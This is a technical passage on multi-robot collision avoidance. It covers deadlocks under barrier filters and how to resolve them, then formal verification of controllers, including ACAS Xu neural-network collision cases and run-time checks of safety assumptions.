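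In the simplest case, two robots are on a line with their goals, and each blocks the other's way. Both prefer to go straight ahead, so the nearest velocity that a barrier-based filter permits is also straight ahead but slower, and the filter never moves them sideways. With a barrier gain of 1 per second, the gap between the two discs from the head-on example shrinks from 2 m to 1.3 cm in 5 seconds, by which time they have almost stopped.

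Grover and colleagues prove that this happens however strong the two robots' controllers are. A more aggressive controller changes which robot must slow down first, but both still come to rest exactly the safety distance apart. They prove the same for three robots with equally strong controllers that start at the corners of an equilateral triangle with goals on the far side. In every deadlock, the pull of each robot's goal exactly balances the push of the neighbours it is about to touch. The safety constraint holds throughout, so a test that counted only collisions would classify these deadlocks as successes.

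The number of possible contact patterns grows rapidly with team size. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) reports 1 pattern for two robots, 4 for three and 18 for four. Its lower bound for N robots, ½(N + 1)(N − 1)!, gives about two million patterns for ten robots.

Velocity obstacles avoid some of these deadlocks because the smallest velocity change that leaves the obstacle is often a turn. But in a slow approach, such as the earlier one at 0.35 m/s, the discs only slow down and never pass each other.

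For two robots in open space, deadlock requires exact alignment, which sensor noise and uneven floors tend to disturb. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) reports that an earlier analysis of two robots found deadlock to be unstable, meaning that a small disturbance grows until they leave it. This result may not carry over to a decentralised team. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) states that such results cover only small groups with central information or jointly chosen actions, and that deadlocks remain stable under purely local control. In a corridor, the walls also keep the robots aligned.

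### Getting the robots past each other

A small random push often ends a two-robot deadlock, but it isn't guaranteed to work. Grover and colleagues note that the push may bring the robots closer than the safety distance, and that the filter that caused the deadlock may cause it again. In their method, the robots detect that they have stalled, then circle each other at exactly the safety distance until they have swapped places. Each then heads for its goal, and the distance between them never decreases again.

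The proof covers two or three robots, and larger teams remain an open problem because they have so many possible contact patterns. The method worked on small wheeled robots, but the researchers had to start them in a simulated deadlock because real robots seldom line up perfectly.

Such a manoeuvre is safest above the filter, because the filter then still checks every command. *FORMULA* (2026) takes this approach for robots moving in formation. Its learned barriers can stall a team in a narrow passage. When the safety penalty dominates and a robot has nearly stopped, the method temporarily moves the reference position the robot is trying to reach. It does not alter the filtered command, so a poor choice of reference may waste time but cannot bypass the filter.

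Other designs prevent deadlock from the start. Rostomyan and colleagues consider robots that cross an intersection along fixed corridors and control only their speed. A central controller keeps them as close as possible to their preferred accelerations but adds a cost that depends on a *yielding matrix*. For two robots, its entries q₁₂ and q₂₁ contribute the term

u_m(q₁₂ − q₂₁)(u₁ − u₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the accelerations and u_m is the strongest braking, a negative number. If q₁₂ is smaller than q₂₁, the cost is lowest when robot 1 accelerates less than robot 2, so robot 1 tends to yield. This breaks the tie before the robots are close enough for the safety constraint to matter, without fixing the order in advance.

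Rostomyan and colleagues prove that deadlock cannot occur with suitable matrices and preferred accelerations. To ensure that a solution always exists, they let the controller violate the barrier condition by a limited amount and enlarge the safety margin to compensate. Part of the violation comes from the brakes' limited strength and remains however high the penalty is.

Sinhmar and colleagues do without a central computer or messages. Each robot keeps to its path and adjusts its speed with a variable z, which is positive when it should speed up and negative when it should slow down:

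τ·dz/dt = −ρz + tanh(w·e).

The evidence e is positive if the robot is due to reach the contested area first and negative if it is due second, and it grows stronger as the conflict becomes more urgent. The constants τ and ρ set how fast z reacts and fades, and the attention w increases with z². A robot that is slightly ahead speeds up, which increases its lead and strengthens the evidence for both robots. A tie is therefore unstable, and even a tiny difference decides which robot goes first. Once their crossing times no longer overlap, the evidence fades and the robots return to their normal speeds.

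Sinhmar and colleagues prove that, under conditions on sensing range, reaction time and acceleration, the robots avoid collisions and settle on an order in finite time. The proof also rules out *livelock*, in which robots keep adjusting without making progress. But speed changes help only if the paths cross. The contested stretch, where a robot is within the safety distance d of the other's path, extends d/sin α on either side of the crossing point, where α is the angle between the paths. This distance is d at 90 degrees and 5.8d at 10 degrees, and it has no limit when two robots approach head-on. In that case one of them has to leave its path, so the method uses a separate path planner.

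### What a learned policy can add

A learned policy above the filter can supply the sideways movement that the filter lacks. Training rewards a robot for reaching its goal, so stalling scores badly, and the policy can learn to bear left when something blocks the way. If all the robots run the same network, this works even in symmetric scenes. Two robots pass each other, and three robots arranged in a triangle move around one another like cars at a roundabout.

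This can happen only if the policy encounters such stalls during training and the reward favours progress strongly enough. The crossing tests described earlier gave mixed results. The learned policy of Fan and colleagues brought more robots to their goals than a version of the reciprocal rule did, but most of the robots that Gadipudi and colleagues trained with an extra reward for satisfying the filter never reached theirs. Neither test measured a learned policy above a velocity-obstacle layer. If its assumptions hold, a filter protects the robots from a badly trained policy, but it cannot make that policy bring them to their goals.

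## What exactly can be verified

A filter protects robots from a bad policy only if the filter itself is correct. Engineers who call a filter verified may have proved any of several properties, and proving one does not prove the others.

### Four things to prove

The *geometric theorem* covers only velocities, like the earlier proof that the reciprocal rule keeps two robots apart. A *model of the moving robot* adds what the geometry leaves out, such as limited brakes and the time between decisions. The *code* is the program that runs on the robot, and it may not compute what the theorem requires. The *match between model and world* covers everything else, such as whether the brakes are as strong as the model assumes and whether the sensors detect every neighbour.

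| Object of proof | Is it easier with a velocity-obstacle layer than with a neural network? |
|---|---|
| Geometric theorem | Yes. The proof is short, and Narkawicz and Muñoz checked a version for aircraft by computer |
| Model of the moving robot | Partly. The rule is explicit, but its basic theorem assumes instant changes of velocity |
| Code | Yes. The program is short and stays the same when engineers retrain the policy |
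| Match between model and world | No. Both depend on the same brakes, sensors and neighbours |

A proof about code shows only that a program matches its specification, so it cannot reveal a mistake in the specification. Engineers could prove that a program implements the constraint printed for NavRL++, and the program would still contain the sign error described earlier.

Mitsch and colleagues report that Täubig, Frese and colleagues (2012) used Isabelle, a program for checking proofs, to show that a C program correctly implements the *dynamic window* algorithm, which avoids obstacles by choosing among short arcs. The project did not verify the robot's motion, and its argument that the algorithm keeps a robot safe was informal and on paper.

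Proving code correct used to take years of expert work, about 20 person-years for the seL4 operating system kernel. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. Some of these results hold only for inputs up to a set size, but the effort involved is becoming a weaker reason to leave a short filter program unproved.

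### Machine-checked proofs for ground robots

Mitsch and colleagues used KeYmaera to work on the model of the moving robot. KeYmaera checks proofs about machines that move continuously while a computer makes decisions at separate moments.

The robot in the proof is a point that drives forward along arcs or straight lines. It can accelerate at up to A and brake at b, and at most ε seconds pass between its decisions. An obstacle may move in any direction and turn at any moment, as long as its speed never exceeds V. These limits are symbolic, so one proof covers every choice of values. To apply the result to a robot with a width, engineers enlarge the obstacles by the robot's shape.

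At each decision the robot may brake, stay at rest, or choose a new curve and acceleration if the gap is large enough. The proof of passive safety shows that while the robot is moving at speed v, the gap d always satisfies

d > v²/(2b) + Vv/b.

The first term is the braking distance, and the second is the farthest an obstacle could travel while the robot stops. If the robot brakes for t seconds, it travels vt − bt²/2 and the obstacle travels at most Vt, so the gap shrinks by no more than the sum of these distances. The robot's speed falls to v − bt. Substituting this speed into the right-hand side reduces the required gap by exactly the same sum, so the inequality still holds. Choosing a new curve requires a larger gap, to allow for the distance travelled and the speed gained before the next decision.

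Mitsch and colleagues proved static, passive, passive friendly and *passive orientation safety*. The last applies to robots that cannot see all around them. Such a robot must avoid everything in its field of view and be able to stop within the area it could see when it chose its curve. Anything that approaches from outside the field of view is responsible for avoiding the robot. Two robots that drive side by side and see only a narrow area ahead could therefore both meet this definition and still collide when their paths cross.

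Further theorems establish passive safety when the robot's measured position or speed has a bounded error, or when its brakes deliver only part of the commanded force. The table applies them to the robot from the crossing test, moving at a steady 2 m/s among others with the same top speed.

| What the robot allows for | Gap it must keep |
|---|---|
| No errors | 1.20 m |
| Speed error of up to 0.1 m/s | 1.27 m |
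| Position error of up to 10 cm | 1.30 m |
| Brakes that deliver at least 80% of their force | 1.45 m |
| Brakes that deliver at least half of their force | 2.20 m |

Each theorem covers only one kind of error. Position error here means error in the robot's knowledge of its own location. Mitsch and colleagues leave errors in the measured distance to an obstacle for future work, and none of the theorems covers an obstacle that the sensors miss.

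It has also been proved that a robot can make progress in simple cases. For example, it can cross an intersection before a deadline if the only other vehicle there never stops or turns back.

These proofs concern the dynamic window algorithm, but the tool ModelPlex makes them useful for other controllers. It turns the verified model into a formula that tests a single decision, and a robot can apply this test to commands from any source, including a learned policy or a velocity-obstacle layer. The robot would then be passively safe among neighbours that ignore it, provided they obey the speed limit. But it would often have to brake at gaps where the reciprocal rule would let it continue.

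People can still make mistakes when they use a machine-checked formula. In the paper by Mitsch and colleagues, the table of minimum distances for passive safety repeats the values for static safety. For a robot and an obstacle that both move at 1 m/s, with a braking deceleration of 1 m/s², the table gives 0.61 m, while the proved formula gives 1.70 m.

### Verifying the network itself: ACAS Xu

If engineers could prove that a network is safe, they could do without a separate safety layer. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers, so its developers compressed the table into 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes.

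The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. The network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and both speeds. It scores five options: "clear of conflict" (no manoeuvre is needed) and a weak or strong turn to either side.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of these networks one at a time. Each network has 300 *ReLUs*, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If we know which units are passing their input on, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex starts with a trial solution that breaks some units' rules, then repairs those units one by one. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same unit five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often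 enough to settle the rest.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, each for every input in some region. Six held for every network tested. One of these, checked on 42 networks, is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead under certain conditions. A seventh property held for 41 of 45 networks, which took 110 hours to establish, and the program ran out of time on the other four. Two properties were false for at least one network, and the check of the last property did not finish. The program used rounded arithmetic, so even its positive results are not strictly guaranteed.

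*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls such properties "only sanity checks" because they do not guarantee safety over time. Suppose a system always orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead, but turns the aircraft left for one second, right for two, left for two, and so on. Every decision satisfies the property, but the aircraft stays within 3 degrees of its original heading and on average flies straight ahead, into the intruder.

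### The collisions that single-network checks missed

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the aircraft they steer. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They counted a collision when the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

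Their method works backwards from the collisions. They divided all the collision states into about 1.27 million small sets and calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. Then they checked whether the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision, rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid to make the check finite. They repeated these steps until no earlier state passed this check or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, beyond the system's range. If the aircraft were that far apart, they had found an encounter that starts safely and ends in a collision, and they replayed it with the original networks and no rounding.

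The search found real collisions within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the aircraft. At that point one of the network's inputs jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, and Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

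Random testing rarely finds such cases. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at one altitude, Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions, or one in 88,000. Even after 150 million encounters, the fastest avoiding aircraft in any collision was flying at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded version of the system is safe if the avoiding aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but the proof checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet in a second, so they could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets would extend the method to continuous time.

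Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved two simpler systems safe, one that orders turns and one that orders climbs and descents. The proof for climbs and descents covers only intruders in level flight. Their networks for turns cover only one pair of speeds, 200 and 185 feet per second. The rounded version of the ACAS Xu networks is also safe at those speeds, and the collisions appeared when Bak and Tran let the speeds vary.

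### Checking a network against a verified envelope

A property of single decisions can guarantee lasting safety if it follows from a proof about the whole system. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts with a verified *envelope*, a rule that defines which actions are safe in each state. The envelope's proof includes a set of states that the machine never leaves if it takes only permitted actions. The remaining step is to prove that the network chooses a permitted action in every state in that set.

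For the ground robot, the set would contain every state where d > v²/(2b) + Vv/b while the robot is moving. The network would have to brake fully or pass the gap test in each of these states. If it does, each decision keeps the robot in the set, so the next decision is also safe and the guarantee has no time limit.

Teuber and colleagues applied this method to networks that advise an aircraft to climb or descend, with an intruder in level flight. A separate network is used after each type of previous advice, and they checked eight of them. They proved that the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe, within about 20 minutes each. The other six can give unsafe advice, in thousands of separate regions of their inputs. In one case, the advice changed from climbing to descending, and the aircraft came dangerously close 6 seconds later. The analysis leaves out "clear of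 conflict" advice. The two safe networks also failed when the intruder could climb or descend.

The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs, and only three of its inputs varied. In the worst case, their method's computing time grows extremely fast with the number of inputs. Fan and colleagues' laser-based policy has more than 1,500 inputs, far more than the method has handled.

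A velocity-obstacle layer avoids most of this work because it checks one velocity in one situation, whereas verifying a network means checking every situation in advance, and again after each retraining. A verified network, however, needs no correction while the robot moves, which saves computing time. The half-planes of the reciprocal rule could serve as the envelope, at least for robots that change velocity instantly. But a network verified this way would still depend on accurate sensors and cooperative neighbours, as the layer does.

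### Checking certificates and assumptions while the system runs

A compromise is to check a learned component only in the states the machine may soon reach. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) does this for learned barriers like those described earlier, which usually lack a proof that they are valid everywhere.

At each step, the program calculates every state the machine could reach within a chosen time under any controls within its limits. If this region includes an unsafe state, the program checks the barrier condition along the part of the barrier's edge inside the region. A ReLU barrier network is linear within each of many small cells, so the check in each cell needs only linear inequalities.

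Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another. For one barrier network, checking all states in advance had not finished after two hours. The running check took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead, and the satellite chose a new action every 100 milliseconds. For the same network, the running check raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead. Looking further ahead finds more faults, but some are in states the satellite would never have reached.

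The guarantee requires every check to finish before the next measurement, so a short average time is not enough. The check must also look ahead by the time the machine needs to reach safety plus two measurement intervals. A robot in the crossing test needs 0.33 seconds to stop, so its check must look about 0.43 seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues warn that the check may take longer near the barrier's edge, and that a fail-safe may act too late if the machine is already about to leave the safe set.

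Zheng and colleagues extend run-time checks to the assumptions behind any guarantee, and use the Simplex architecture to switch controllers when an assumption fails. They caution that some assumptions depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, and that others take too long to check. For instance, a robot cannot observe whether it has overlooked someone. They recommend that a perception component output "unknown" when its estimate is uncertain, instead of a value that may be wrong.

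Detecting a failed assumption does not restore the guarantee. Suppose a robot in the crossing test assumes a speed limit of 2 m/s, then detects a neighbour approaching at 3 m/s when the gap is 1.30 m. The robot would have needed a gap of 1.58 m to avoid a collision at that speed. Even if it brakes as soon as it can, the robot will still be moving at about 0.5 m/s when they collide. A verified layer therefore needs to keep some extra distance so that the responses in the table can start in time.

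| Assumption | What the robot can monitor | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours stay within a known speed and acceleration | Changes in their measured positions | Brake, then use higher limits and larger gaps |
| The robot's brakes are as strong as the model assumes | Commanded against measured deceleration | Recalculate with the weaker brakes and lower the top speed |
| Measurements are recent and their errors bounded | Time stamps, and disagreement between sensors | Widen the margins as the data age, then stop |
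| The sensors detect every obstacle | Only indirectly, through a second type of sensor | Treat doubtful space as occupied and slow down |
| Each neighbour does its half of the avoiding | Its change of velocity over the next few control periods | Make the whole change, or brake while the passive-safety gap remains |
| A permitted action exists | Whether the optimisation finds a solution | Carry out the backup manoeuvre checked in the previous period |
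| The filter finishes in time | A separate timer | Carry out the same backup without waiting for the result |
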